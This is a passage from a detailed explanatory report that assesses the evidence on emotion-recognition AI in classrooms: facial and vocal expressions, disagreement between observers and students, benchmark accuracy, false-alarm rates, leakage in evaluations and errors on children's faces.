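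Smiles are also an unreliable sign of how someone feels. Psychologists have long regarded the "Duchenne" smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the lips, as a sign of real happiness. But in two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 winners in one and 25 of 119 in the other smiled this way. Whether fighters were interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy they said they were.

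Young children can also smile to be polite. In another experiment in the review, preschoolers expected a reward but unwrapped a disappointing gift, such as a broken pair of cheap sunglasses. They smiled and thanked the adult, though many looked down, slumped and made unhappy remarks about the gift. Students may also smile out of politeness in class, where teachers and classmates can see them nearly all day.

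There is even less evidence about the feelings that matter most in lessons. Barrett and colleagues found too few studies of spontaneous facial movements in other emotions to draw any conclusion about reliability or specificity. Some researchers have proposed that a confused face typically has lowered eyebrows, tightened eyelids and a tilted head, and that a bored face typically has closed eyes and a tilted head. But lowered eyebrows and tightened eyelids are also part of a standard description of the angry face, so Leila's frown would fit either confusion or anger even if both descriptions were right.

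### What basic emotion theorists reply

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) argues against basic emotion theory but describes it fairly. In the paper's account, the theory holds that each basic emotion has a typical expression and that people vary around it, so not everyone scowls whenever they are angry. The theory also holds that people make the typical expression often enough when they feel the emotion, and rarely enough when they don't, for an observer to infer the feeling with confidence.

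Defenders explain the remaining variation by pointing out that people follow social rules about which feelings to show and suppress some expressions on purpose. They add that experiments provoke emotions in different ways, that researchers make errors when they measure faces, and that a short film clip in a laboratory may cause only mild anger, which might not show. Many defenders also now propose distinct expressions for 20 or more emotions, rather than the original six, and these expressions combine the face with the head, body or voice.

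This is a reasonable answer to the 19% figure, since a hidden expression doesn't refute the theory, but it is less useful to a school. Classrooms have many social rules about showing feelings, and the software is supposed to find students who hide their boredom from the teacher.

The best recent evidence that faces carry information about feelings comes from Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people's faces as they watched short videos. The 2,185 videos showed things like births, funerals, accidents and practical jokes. Participants chose from 34 emotions to describe what they felt. About 1,300 of them, mostly in North America and Europe, answered in English, and 61 answered in Japanese. The researchers then tested how well the facial expressions predicted the reported feelings.

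The researchers first averaged across viewers, so that each video had one average expression and one average feeling. The expressions predicted the feelings well, with a correlation of about 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Faces carried information about at least 12 kinds of feeling, twice as many as the classic six. Random facial movements could not produce these results.

Barrett and colleagues found in their review that people make most of the expected faces more often than chance would predict. They conclude that facial movements carry information, but that the meaning depends heavily on the situation.

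Individual viewers were much harder to predict. Cowen and colleagues describe predictions from one person's expressions as only modestly accurate. A single response captured 14.5% of the variance in average expression in the United States and 3.1% in Japan.

Averaging explains much of the difference. Part of a viewer's expression is a reaction that most people have to the same video, and the rest is personal and depends on the viewer's mood, habits and sense of humour. When many faces are averaged, the personal parts mostly cancel out. If the shared part accounts for 14.5% of the variation in one face, and the personal parts are unrelated between viewers, the shared part accounts for n × 0.145 / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.145) of the variation in the average of n faces. That comes to 76% for 19 faces, roughly the number of English-language participants per video.

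A teacher who wants to know about one child has only one face to read, so individual differences don't average out, and the child's individual reaction is what the teacher wants to know about. A lecturer might learn from a class average that a joke fell flat, and Qu's hope that lecturers could learn when students get bored fits this evidence fairly well. But the average can't show whether Leila was the one who enjoyed the joke. It is also useful only when everyone is reacting to the same thing, which isn't the case when thirty students are working on different problems.

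Ordinary faces probably also reveal less than the faces in this experiment. The researchers told participants to "use your face expressively" because some people in earlier trials had said they held back their reactions. Students get no such instruction. The researchers also chose videos to provoke feelings, which most lessons are not designed to do. The authors included staff of Google and of Hume AI, a company that develops emotion recognition software.

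Even professional actors express the same emotion in many different ways. Le Mau and colleagues studied 604 photographs of actors, each posing in response to a written scene. In one scene, a biker leaves a bar as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. A group of 839 participants rated the emotions in the scenes, and three trained coders recorded which facial muscles each actor had moved. Only fear, happiness and surprise had expressions that were even moderately reliable and specific. Anger did not, although it had more photographs than any other emotion.

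Still photographs leave out movement, and an actor in a studio may not feel anything. But if skilled actors don't agree on what anger looks like, a system trained on a few actors' standard poses will miss much of the emotion it was built to detect.

A third group of theorists thinks both sides are looking for the wrong unit. In *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019) defend appraisal theory, which holds that parts of an expression come from a person's evaluations of what is happening, and that an observer works out those evaluations first and guesses the emotion from them. On this view, a frown might reflect a judgement that something is in the way. That would fit anger, confusion and hard concentration equally well, which would explain why software mixes them up. It would also mean a camera could at best detect that Leila had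 hit an obstacle, and how she felt about it would still be a guess.

Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023) point out in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* that the dispute is still open, and they want researchers to study whole bodies in motion instead of isolated faces. Schools don't have to wait for the outcome, because neither side's evidence supports reading one child's feeling from one expression. Even Dacher Keltner, a prominent defender of distinct emotional expressions and a co-author of the video experiment, has written with Daniel Cordaro that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between facial or vocal cues and every experience of an emotion.

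### How much the situation helps

People seldom see a face on its own, and the context affects how they interpret it. In experiments that Barrett and colleagues describe, viewers judged a scowling face to be determined or puzzled depending on the story that came with it. Le Mau and colleagues also asked one group to judge the actors' faces alone and another to judge them alongside the scenes. The emotions people saw in a face varied with the scene.

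People who match faces to a short list of emotion words agree with one another much more than people who describe the faces in their own words. Anyone who labels training videos by choosing from four or five states is also using a short list, so some of the agreement that developers report is due to the limited choice of answers.

*I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026) examines how software interprets a face without the context of the task. The study used 36 video clips of adults building a wooden bird feeder while a robot fetched materials. Online observers described the person's emotions in their own words, often writing that the person looked focused or content. A conventional system that classified the face and listed nearby objects tended to give more negative readings than the observers. Two vision-language models, which could process the whole scene, produced descriptions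 closer to the observers'.

The vision-language models had an advantage because they could write sentences. When the researchers limited one of them to a single word from the usual seven (the six basic emotions and neutral, with no word for concentration), its labels were no longer significantly closer to the observers' descriptions than the older system's were.

Hong and colleagues showed that context brings software's judgments closer to those of human onlookers, which is useful only if the onlookers are right. Despite the paper's title, nobody in this comparison asked the people in the clips whether they were mad or focused.

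### Learners and judges watching the same video

In *Detection of Emotions during Learning with AutoTutor*, Graesser, McDaniel and colleagues (2006) compared onlookers' judgments of what learners felt with the learners' own. They had 28 undergraduates at the University of Memphis spend 32 minutes with AutoTutor, a program that teaches through typed conversation, here about computer hardware, operating systems or the internet. A camera recorded each student's face, and software recorded the screen.

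Immediately afterwards, the students watched both recordings of their own session. The video stopped every 20 seconds, and they chose the state that best described them at that point: boredom, confusion, flow, frustration, delight, surprise or neutral. They could also pause it themselves to mark a feeling between stops. A week later, each student did the same for another student's session. Two research assistants with extensive training in tutoring dialogue and in coding facial movements with the Facial Action Coding System also judged every session.

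The table gives their agreement as kappa.

| Who was compared | All judgements | Fixed 20-second stops | Moments people chose to mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner and another student | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Learner and first trained judge | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Learner and second trained judge | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| The two trained judges | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The trained judges agreed with the learners only slightly more than chance, at 0.14 and 0.16. They agreed with each other more, at 0.36. Fellow students agreed with the learners least, although they had used AutoTutor themselves and studied the same topic.

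Kappa is easier to understand when converted to a rough percentage of agreement. At the fixed stops, the four sets of judgements averaged about 37% neutral, 21% confusion, 19% flow and 17% boredom, with other states making up the rest. Two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree about 25% of the time. On that basis, a trained judge agreed with the learner at about one stop in three, and the two judges agreed with each other at a little under half of the stops.

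The gap between those two figures matters for emotion AI because developers usually check their labels by measuring whether the people who made them agree. High agreement shows only that the labels are consistent, since two judges with the same training can make the same mistakes. For example, they may both call a blank face "neutral" when the student is bored.

Agreement rose sharply at the moments people chose to mark, reaching 0.71 between the judges. Confusion, delight and frustration made up about three-quarters of these moments, whereas flow, boredom and neutral dominated the fixed stops. So people can sometimes recognise some feelings from the outside, at least when the feeling is strong enough to make somebody stop the tape. Even then, the trained judges' agreement with the learners was only 0.24 and 0.31.

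A classroom camera scores faces at regular intervals, much as the video stopped every 20 seconds, so most of what it scores will be ordinary moments with little to see. Developers can unintentionally hide this problem when they select their data. Intel kept only the data on which most of its psychologists agreed. That is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it can remove the unclear moments that fill a real lesson, and a system tested on the remaining data will look better than it is.

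This was a small study of university students, and the judges were trained assistants, not experienced teachers. Graesser and colleagues could not say whether skill at reading faces or experience of teaching would help more. A teacher who has known a student for a year might well score above 0.16. But the judges had the advantage of seeing the student's screen and following the whole conversation with the tutor, neither of which most classroom cameras record.

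### Observers saw concentration, students reported boredom

In *Says Who?* (2024), Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues found a similar split among younger students in an ordinary school. They followed 124 middle school pupils in the south-eastern United States as they played Crystal Island during science lessons. Players of the game learn microbiology while investigating a disease outbreak on a remote island.

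Two trained observers watched pupils in a set order and recorded the first emotional state they saw in each, taking up to 20 seconds to identify it. Each had qualified by agreeing with a trainer at a kappa above 0.6. They made 1,716 observations. The pupils also reported their own feelings inside the game, when a character texted to ask how they were. They made 547 reports, nearly all prompted by the game when a pupil reached a milestone.

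Observers coded over 80% of their observations as engaged concentration, and roughly 5% each as boredom, confusion and frustration. The pupils said they were focused in only 28.9% of their reports and bored in 31.7%. A school that relied on the observers would have concluded that nearly everyone was absorbed in the game, and would have missed much of the boredom the pupils reported.

The two sets of figures don't show how often an observer was wrong about a particular pupil, because they come from different moments. The observers sampled the whole lesson, while the game's question appeared mainly at milestones, which may be points where concentration breaks. The question also interrupts the pupil. The AutoTutor study doesn't have this problem, since learners and judges labelled the same stretches of video, but it had far fewer students. The studies have different weaknesses, but in both the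 outside view differs a lot from the student's.

Zambrano and colleagues then tried to compare the two views at the same moments. They trained one set of detectors on the observers' labels and another on the pupils' reports, and ran both on nearly 16,000 segments of play, each 20 seconds long. The detectors used data from game logs, such as how long a pupil spent reading or testing a hypothesis, and no cameras.

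The two sets of detectors agreed only weakly. Correlations between matching detectors were 0.24 for happiness or delight, 0.20 for focus, 0.16 for frustration, 0.09 for boredom and 0.01 for confusion. The boredom detector trained on pupils' reports correlated more strongly with the observer-trained detector for confusion (0.17) than with the one for boredom. Pupils could also report feeling nervous, which the observers had no code for. The detector for nervousness correlated most strongly with the observer-trained detector for delight, but at only 0.08.

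Some of this disagreement is noise, because none of the detectors was very accurate. The correlations are also about logs, so they don't measure how well anyone reads a face. But they do show that the choice of label affects the finished system. Two developers could use the same pupils and data and build boredom detectors that rarely agree, because one labelled the data by asking the pupils and the other by watching them.

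### How excited a voice sounds and how excited the speaker feels

El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, ran a similar test on speech. They trained models on podcast recordings that listeners had rated for valence and arousal. They then tested the models on 273 monologues of about two minutes each, whose speakers had rated their own feelings as soon as they finished talking.

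A model that used the sound of the voice predicted listeners' ratings of arousal fairly well, with a concordance correlation (CCC) of 0.48. Against the speakers' own ratings, the figure fell to 0.03, which is close to no agreement. The drop was smaller for valence, where models that used the words scored a little over 0.6 against listeners' ratings and about 0.3 against speakers' own.

Tone of voice was a good guide to arousal in the research on Finnish speech, but only to how worked up people sounded. The researchers compared the software's judgments with those of listeners, not with what the speakers felt. A student who sounds calm while reading aloud may be terrified.

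Better models trained on listeners' ratings wouldn't solve this, because the listeners' ratings themselves differ from the speakers'. When the researchers compared listeners' ratings of short segments with the speakers' ratings of the same monologues, the CCC was −0.04 for arousal and 0.30 for valence. A model that reproduced the listeners' ratings perfectly would get the same scores when compared with the speakers' ratings.

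Results looked much better on a second collection, of acted conversations, where the sound-based model reached 0.53 for arousal and 0.42 for valence against the speakers' own ratings. But these speakers had rated themselves after watching recordings of their performances, which put them partly in the position of an outside observer. El-Tawil and colleagues think watching the recordings is probably why the speakers' ratings were closer to other people's.

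This matters when a company reports that its product agrees with what students say they feel, because students who rate themselves from a video replay may produce better agreement than students who answer on the spot. It also makes the AutoTutor result more striking, since those learners had watched themselves on video and still disagreed with the judges.

Predictions of valence were better when the subject mattered more to the speaker. The researchers had a language model score each monologue's personal significance from 1 to 5. The best model's CCC with the speaker's own rating was 0.8 for the most significant monologues, 0.49 at level 4, and near zero at levels 1 and 2. These figures call for some caution because the same language model both scored the significance and made the best predictions, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its scores by hand.

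If the pattern holds in schools, the software would work best on students whose feelings a teacher could learn by listening to them, which would make it less useful. A student who talks for two minutes about being afraid of failing would sit at the top of the scale. But much of what students say in class is short and impersonal, such as "x equals four" or "can I go to the toilet?", and would presumably sit at the bottom.

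### Students can be wrong about themselves too

Developers can reasonably reply that low agreement with self-reports proves little, because self-reports are unreliable. Barrett and colleagues note that people may not notice what they are feeling, and that some have trouble putting their feelings into words, a condition called alexithymia. Zambrano and colleagues add that students may give the answer that makes them look good, or pick anything to get back to the game. Students may also use the same word for different experiences, and asking about a feeling can change it. In one earlier project, labeling videos of themselves made students so uncomfortable that the researchers gave up on the method.

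Errors like these lower agreement even when the observer is right, so a kappa of 0.16 doesn't mean the judges were wrong every time they differed from the learner. But the errors would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. If a trained judge matches the learner at about one stop in three and is always right, then learners must be wrong about their own state at about two stops in three, even though they report it minutes after the event with a video to remind them.

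The judges can't always have been right, either. They gave different labels at 52 of every 100 fixed stops. If only one label can be correct each time, at least one judge was wrong at each of those stops, so on average each judge was right at most 74% of the time. That limit holds whatever the learners felt, and the true figure could be far lower.

No bodily measurement can yet establish what a student feels, though some researchers do put sensors on students' wrists. Barrett and colleagues report that hundreds of experiments have found no pattern of heart rate, breathing, sweating or brain activity that reliably identifies a particular emotion. When people are angry, for example, their blood pressure may rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers also need to know when someone is angry before they can look for the bodily signs of anger, and for that they usually rely on the person's own report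 or their own judgment. The review therefore recommends that papers on emotion recognition use the word "agreement" instead of "accuracy".

So there is no gold standard, as Graesser and colleagues said of their own data. They suggested that learners might be better judges of some emotions and experts of others, or that a combined score might be the easiest to defend. Zambrano and colleagues argue further that both labels can be correct. A pupil who finds microbiology dull but wants a good mark may work steadily while feeling bored, so an observer could correctly record "engaged concentration" and the pupil could correctly report "bored".

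Their results give this idea some support. Pupils whom the report-based detector rated as more bored tended to have less confidence in their ability to do science, while those whom the observer-based detector rated as more bored tended to learn less from the game (a correlation of −0.39). Higher boredom ratings from either detector went with lower interest. An observer's label may therefore be more useful to a teacher deciding whether an activity is working.

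A stranger's guess from a video is a poor basis for telling parents that their child was unhappy on Tuesday. The child's own account, though imperfect, is better evidence of how the child felt. A system trained on observer labels can at best support a statement like "most observers would say this student looks confused", but few dashboards present their results that way.

The two kinds of error also differ in how easy they are to correct. If Leila says she's fine when she is lost, her teacher can ask her to explain the next step, and her confusion will soon show. If software records that she was confused when she wasn't, she can't dispute the label unless she knows it exists.

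## How often are the systems wrong in a real lesson?

There is still no dependable error rate for emotion AI in ordinary lessons. Most tests use recorded clips of students at a computer and count an answer as right if it matches an observer's label, even if the student felt something else. The systems often miss confusion and frustration even by this measure, but their accuracy scores can still be fairly high because the students in the clips seldom seem confused or frustrated.

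### How to score 77% by doing nothing

Researchers usually test these systems on DAiSEE, the collection of webcam clips behind the software that labelled Leila. Gupta, D'Cunha and colleagues (2016) filmed 112 students aged 18 to 30 in places such as dorm rooms, libraries and crowded labs. Each student watched one educational and one recreational video, about 20 minutes in all. Online workers rated the engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration in each ten-second clip from very low to very high. The students had no teacher, no classmates to talk to and no exercise to get stuck on, so the clips don't closely resemble a real lesson.

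Of the 8,925 labelled clips Li counted, 6,887 (77.2%) have the lowest level of frustration. The yes-or-no version of the test counts only that level as "not frustrated", so a program that never reports frustration would be right 77.2% of the time. One that never reports confusion would be right 66.7% of the time.

In September 2026, Li compared 11 methods on 1,638 test clips. A model called VideoSwinEmotion had the best mean accuracy across the four states, at 56.7%, but it detected only 14.8% of the frustration and 10.9% of the confusion. Its accuracy on confusion alone was 68.9%. Its other scores imply that about 69.3% of the test clips showed no confusion, so a program that always answered "not confused" would have been slightly more accurate.

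Li chose VideoSwinEmotion for its accuracy before finishing the comparison, and used it in the trial with ten students. An experienced instructor found its engagement and boredom readings easy to interpret, but nobody has yet checked the model's output against human ratings of that class.

Recall, the share of real cases a detector catches, means little without the false alarm rate, because a detector that flags every student catches all the frustrated ones. The table shows both figures for five of the methods.

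| Method | Frustration caught | False alarm rate | Confusion caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoSwinEmotion | 14.8% | 5.6% | 10.9% | 5.5% |
| SE-ResNet50+LSTM | 24.8% | 16.4% | 43.9% | 34.4% |
| ResNet18+TCN | 52.1% | 32.5% | 53.9% | 41.9% |
| Logistic regression | 62.4% | 58.6% | 62.2% | 61.9% |
| Li's lightweight model | 15.3% | 17.7% | 42.9% | 47.2% |

If a detector flags a state equally often in students who are in it and students who aren't, its alarms carry no information. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, comes close to this. Li's own lightweight model does slightly worse. It flagged confusion in 42.9% of the clips with confusion and in 47.2% of the clips without it. A model of this design processed Leila's frown, so on these figures the "confused" label on her dashboard was no evidence that she was confused.

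ResNet18+TCN has the most even results, catching just over half of the cases, but it also flags about a third of the clips without frustration and two-fifths of those without confusion. Li's main measure of balance is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each level of a state and weights every level equally, so ignoring a rare level lowers a model's score. Li reports a mean of 47.70% for the lightweight model, the highest of the 11, but the four scores listed for that model average only 39.58%. The highest mean that matches its listed scores is 45.58%, from SE-ResNet50+LSTM.

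Li hypothesizes that these results come more from a shortage of clearly labelled examples than from weak software. Only 100 clips are labelled as very high confusion and 87 as very high frustration, about 1% each. Bigger models didn't solve the problem. The largest, 167 times the size of the lightweight one, caught 42.5% of the confusion, almost the same share as the smaller model. The hypothesis rests on one training run with one dataset.

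Others blame the quality of the labels. *Revisiting Annotations in Online Student Engagement* (2024) reports inconsistencies in DAiSEE's engagement labels and describes relabelling more than 7,000 videos. *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (2025) argues that such inconsistency makes models less reliable on new data. Under both explanations, better data could improve the systems. A third possibility is that ten seconds of a student's face often doesn't show how engaged the student is, in which case more labels would help much less.

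### Why most alarms can be false

Software that checks each of 25 students once a minute makes 1,000 checks in a 40-minute lesson. Suppose students are frustrated at 5% of those checks, and the detector has a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%, which is better than any method in the table.

Students are frustrated in 50 of 1,000 moments, and the detector catches 30 of those 50. It also flags 10% of the other 950, which adds 95 false alarms. The teacher gets 125 alarms, about three a minute, and only 30 are right, a precision of 24%.

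The detector is right in 885 of the 1,000 moments, so its developer could truthfully advertise 88.5% accuracy. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 95% accurate.

As with the Moodle detector, precision depends on the base rate:

precision = (recall × base rate) / [recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

The next table keeps the detector the same and changes only the base rate.

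| Moments with frustration | Alarms | Correct alarms | Precision | Frustrated moments missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 105 | 6 | 6% | 4 |
| 5% | 125 | 30 | 24% | 20 |
| 10% | 150 | 60 | 40% | 40 |
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 80 |
| 30% | 250 | 180 | 72% | 120 |
| 50% | 350 | 300 | 86% | 200 |

An alarm from this detector is more likely to be right than wrong once students are frustrated more than one-seventh of the time. The precision needed depends on how the alarms are used. If the teacher only glances at the student, a precision of 24% might be tolerable, although three alarms a minute would be exhausting. If the school stores each alarm in the student's record, about three out of four entries would be false. The alarms are most reliable when half the class is frustrated, but a teacher would probably notice that without software.

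Real base rates vary widely. For *Context-Aware Academic Emotion Dataset and Benchmark*, Zhao, Xuan and colleagues (2025) filmed university students in lectures and while they studied alone. Observers labelled 65.2% of the clips neutral, 19.9% distracted, 7.4% tired, 6.1% as showing enjoyment and 1.4% confused. In the AutoTutor study, where students answered difficult questions one to one, confusion made up about 21% of the judgements at the fixed stops. A confusion detector with the same recall and false alarm rate as the one in the example would have a precision of about 8% at the 1.4% base rate and 61% at the 21% base rate. A company that tests its product on a demanding tutoring program can therefore report a much higher precision than the product would have in an ordinary lecture.

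The example also uses figures that favor the software. With ResNet18+TCN's figures for frustration, the same lesson would produce about 335 alarms, of which 26 would be right, a precision of 8%.

Developers can reduce false alarms by having the software raise an alarm only after it detects frustration twice in a row. If the errors were independent and the frustration lasted through both checks, the false alarm rate in the example would fall from 10% to 1%, and recall would fall from 60% to 36%. Precision would rise from 24% to about 65%. But errors about the same student are rarely independent. If the software mistakes a student's resting face for a frown, it will probably make the same mistake a minute later and keep raising false alarms about that student.

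### What general AI models make of students

The published results for general vision-language models on individual students are poor so far. Wang and colleagues took their 5,000 pictures from recordings of 82 students, with 1,000 for each of the five states, so random guessing would score 20%. Meta's Llama-3.2-11B labelled 51% correctly, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B labelled 55% correctly.

The models' performance varied widely between states, which the averages don't show. Both recognised happiness well, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.92 and 0.83 out of 1. For confusion, Qwen scored 0.65 and Llama only 0.27. Of the 1,000 distracted students, one model found about 10 and the other about 20. Wang and colleagues don't break down the wrong answers, but the models must have called nearly all the other distracted students confused, happy, tired or neutral. When a model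 did answer "distracted", it was right, so a company could advertise perfect precision even if its detector missed 98% of distracted students.

Goyal and colleagues tested how well five models rated students' engagement, rather than emotion, in 300 DAiSEE clips. None of the models reached a kappa above about 0.10 against the official labels. With two of the three prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 82% to 95% of the students "barely engaged", although only 28% had that label. When it rated the same pictures three times, with a setting that allows some random variation, it gave the same rating every time for only 68% of them.

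The models did much better on photographs of whole classrooms, where GPT-4o and CLIP, an older OpenAI model, reached kappas of about 0.6 with their best prompts. But the correct answers were based on visible behaviour. A raised hand got the top score, reading or writing got the next one, and a phone or a bowed head got the lowest. GPT-4o's best prompt listed the same behaviours. The result shows that a model can detect raised hands and phones, which is useful, but not that it can identify which students are interested.

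Both studies used models that are old or small by the standards of late 2026, and published tests of today's leading models on students' emotions are hard to find. Platt and colleagues tried a newer kind of model that reasons step by step, but they gave it body and gaze coordinates instead of pictures, asked it about attention rather than emotions, and describe their findings as preliminary. The latest models would very likely notice more phones and turned heads than Llama or Qwen did. It is not known whether they can recognise confusion any better, so a school that bought such a system now would have to test that itself.

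### How much lesson context helps

Developers can fairly object that software has an unnecessarily hard task if it sees only a student's face, whereas a teacher can also see the phone under the desk. Zhao and colleagues designed their study around this objection. Their dataset, RAER, contains 2,649 clips of 136 students in classrooms, libraries, laboratories and dormitories, and each clip shows the student's surroundings as well as the face. In one clip, a woman appears to be studying, but the wider picture shows that she is using her phone.

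Their system processes the cropped face and the full frame separately, follows each over time and then combines them. The researchers tested each input alone and both together. Average recall gives each of the five states equal weight, so random guessing would score about 20%.

| What the system used | Average recall | Distraction caught |
|---|---|---|
| Face only | 61.2% | 51.4% |
| Full frame only | 58.0% | 70.5% |
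| Face and full frame | 68.0% | 70.5% |

Context clearly helps the system detect distraction. It caught about 20 more of the roughly 105 distracted clips in the test set when it could use the surroundings. The full frame alone was worse overall because recall fell sharply for enjoyment and confusion. The researchers think recall fell because the system overlooked the face, which takes up little of the picture.

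The gain is largest for states that can be inferred from an object or an action. A phone on the desk is fairly good evidence of distraction, but the surroundings are weaker evidence of why someone is frowning. There is also very little evidence on confusion, which accounts for 1.4% of the collection, or about 37 clips, of which only seven or so would be in the test set. One more or one fewer correct answer would change the recall for confusion by about 14 percentage points.

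RAER is closer to a real lesson than DAiSEE, but it leaves out much of what makes lessons difficult for these systems. Two teachers cut the recordings into clips where they noticed a change of emotion, and the researchers excluded students who were blurred or mostly hidden. They then kept only the clips on which two sets of labels were consistent. The 68.0% is average recall, which doesn't show how many alarms would be false in a room where two-thirds of the moments are neutral. When the researchers applied the system to ten-year-olds, average recall fell to 41.4% and the system detected none of their confusion.

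The objection is therefore partly right. Context makes software better at recognising what a student is doing, which might be enough for a school that only wants to detect phone use. The evidence that context helps software recognise feelings is much weaker, and using context requires the camera to record more of the student's surroundings.

### When the label lands on the wrong child

Voice systems can also detect an emotion correctly but attribute it to the wrong student. In the maths classes that Chrzan and colleagues studied, students recorded voice samples of 30 to 60 seconds in advance for the software to compare with the classroom audio. Even so, it named the right student for only 39.0% of student turns from voice alone, and 50.3% with clues from the transcript.

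Most students don't speak for long enough for the system to identify them reliably. Of the 1,030 student turns in the test, 510 lasted a second or less, and the system named the right student for 41.0% of these, even with the transcript. It was right for 79.2% of turns longer than ten seconds, but there were only 24 of them. A system that used only these long turns would make fewer mistakes, but it would have almost nothing to report about students who answer in a word or two.

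The test excluded overlapping talk, which would have made the results worse. The eight recordings contained 3,999 turns, including some in which several students spoke at once, the whole class answered together or nobody could make out the words. The researchers removed the turns they couldn't assign to one person, which left 2,801. That was reasonable, since a test needs a known correct answer, but a live system would still have to handle the other 30%. If it had to name a student for each of those turns, many of the labels would be guesses.

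Identification errors add to the emotion errors. In the example with 125 frustration alarms, 30 were right about the emotion. If the alarms came from voices, and the system identified the speaker correctly half the time regardless of emotion, only about 15 of the 125 would be right about both the emotion and the student. Each mix-up also causes two errors, because one student gets another student's label and the student who needed help gets none.

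Chrzan and colleagues built their system for research on classroom talk and teacher feedback, not for detecting emotion. A shortlist of possible speakers can be enough for that research, and the right student was among the top five candidates 78.2% of the time. But an emotion has to be recorded under one student's name. Giving each student a separate microphone would avoid much of the difficulty of identifying who spoke.

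### What lies behind claims of 90%

Some papers report accuracy above 90%, far better than any result on DAiSEE's harder questions. In judging these figures, it usually matters most how the developers divided the data between training and testing and where the labels came from.

If developers pick recordings at random to set aside for testing, the same people appear in both the training and the test data. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) calls this subject leakage. The model can learn how a particular person sounds when angry, which is little help with a stranger. The problem extends beyond emotion research: the paper cites a review that found some form of leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 fields.

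*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows how much the split between training and test data can affect results. It re-examines Ahmed's 2023 method for recognising emotion in acted speech. Ahmed added altered copies of the recordings and then split them all at random, so versions of the same recording could end up in both the training and test data. The paper's strict test used only speakers who were absent from the training data.

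| Speech collection | Published accuracy | Random split, repeated | New speakers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMO-DB, 10 speakers | 91.9% | 92.2% | 54.4% |
| RAVDESS, 24 speakers | 94.0% | 83.3% | 38.7% |
| SAVEE, 4 speakers | 91.1% | 85.3% | 26.1% |

The repeated tests didn't fully reproduce two of the published scores, so the fairest comparison is between the last two columns, where scores still drop by 38 to 59 percentage points. The last column is the most relevant to a school, because its students won't be in the training data. But the tests used clean recordings of actors performing emotions, so even that column doesn't predict how well the systems would work in a classroom.

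The DAiSEE dataset avoids this mistake by keeping each student's clips on one side of the split. Gupta and colleagues report 94.6% accuracy on it at deciding whether a student is engaged. That figure is high because 94.3% of the clips have one of the two upper levels of engagement, so answering "engaged" every time would do almost as well. When the same model had to choose among all four levels, its accuracy was 57.9%.

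A high score for the common or obvious state can also hide a lower score for the one a teacher wants to find. *An Experimental Platform for Real-Time Students Engagement Measurements from Video* reports 90% agreement with the labels for emotionally engaged students but 73% for disengaged ones, so the system got more than a quarter of the disengaged cases wrong.

*Design of interactive feedback system for university online education classroom* recently claimed 93.3%, but the figure is hard to interpret from the abstract, which omits the train-test split, the source of the labels and the recall for each emotion. The system might be good, but the figure could equally come from testing on students whose data was also used in training, or from one emotion being very common in the data.

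The most relevant claim comes from Nguyen, Dao and colleagues (2026), who installed cameras in a primary, a secondary and a high school in Hanoi. Their paper, *Energy-Efficient IoT Application for Real-Time Multi-Student Emotion Recognition*, describes software that combines the expressions it detects into a score for the whole class and sorts the class into one of four states. They report 88% accuracy overall, with 90.3% for "active participation" and 78.5% for "disengaged".

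Three trained annotators labelled these states by judging each five-minute stretch of video. The researchers tried 15,625 combinations of emotion weights on the labelled stretches, and also used labelled lessons to set the cut-offs between states. They don't state whether they kept any class entirely out of this tuning, so the 88% may partly measure how well they fitted the software to these particular lessons. For individual faces, a neural network proposed the emotion labels before experts reviewed them, and its suggestions may have influenced the experts.

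The paper also contradicts itself about what the scores mean. A class score above 0.64 means active participation in one passage and disengagement in another. The second reading fits the paper's other figures, so a school that installed the software with the first would mistake its best lessons for its worst, and vice versa.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend using the results for a class as a whole, not to adjust to individual students. They acknowledge that anger or sadness, which their system treats as a sign of disengagement, may come from a student who is concentrating on a hard problem.

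## Which students are misread more often?

An overall error rate is an average, so it can hide a group of students whom a system misreads much more often than the rest. The clearest differences measured so far depend on what the camera captures, such as an open mouth, dim light or an awkward angle. Two studies from 2026 have conflicting results on skin tone. There is good reason to expect more errors for students with disabilities and students from cultures with different rules about showing emotion, but researchers have rarely measured these errors directly.

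### Adult software on children's faces

Most emotion AI was trained on pictures of adults. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (Hallmen, Kampa and André, 2026) tested five such models on four collections of photographs of children from preschool age to 17. The models assign one of eight labels (the six basic emotions, contempt and neutral), so the results don't cover confusion or boredom.

The table shows accuracy on two of the four collections, and on adults for comparison. RaFD contains studio pictures of children posing face-on. CAFE contains 1,192 more varied portraits of children aged 2 to 8, some with open mouths. The adult pictures come from AffectNet, a large collection of photographs from the internet.

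| Model | Children, studio poses (RaFD) | Children, varied portraits (CAFE) | Adults, internet photographs (AffectNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoNet | 96.3% | 63.4% | 59.1% |
| EmotiEffLib | 95.0% | 63.7% | 67.5% |
| DDAMFN++ | 96.3% | 63.6% | 65.4% |
| OpenFace 3.0 | 88.7% | 49.2% | 53.6% |
| LibreFace | 66.2% | 57.5% | 49.8% |

Every model did worse on the varied portraits than on the studio poses, four of them by more than 30 percentage points. The children in CAFE were posing too, so the models would probably do even worse in a real lesson. If a company claims 96% accuracy on children, a school should ask what kind of pictures it used.

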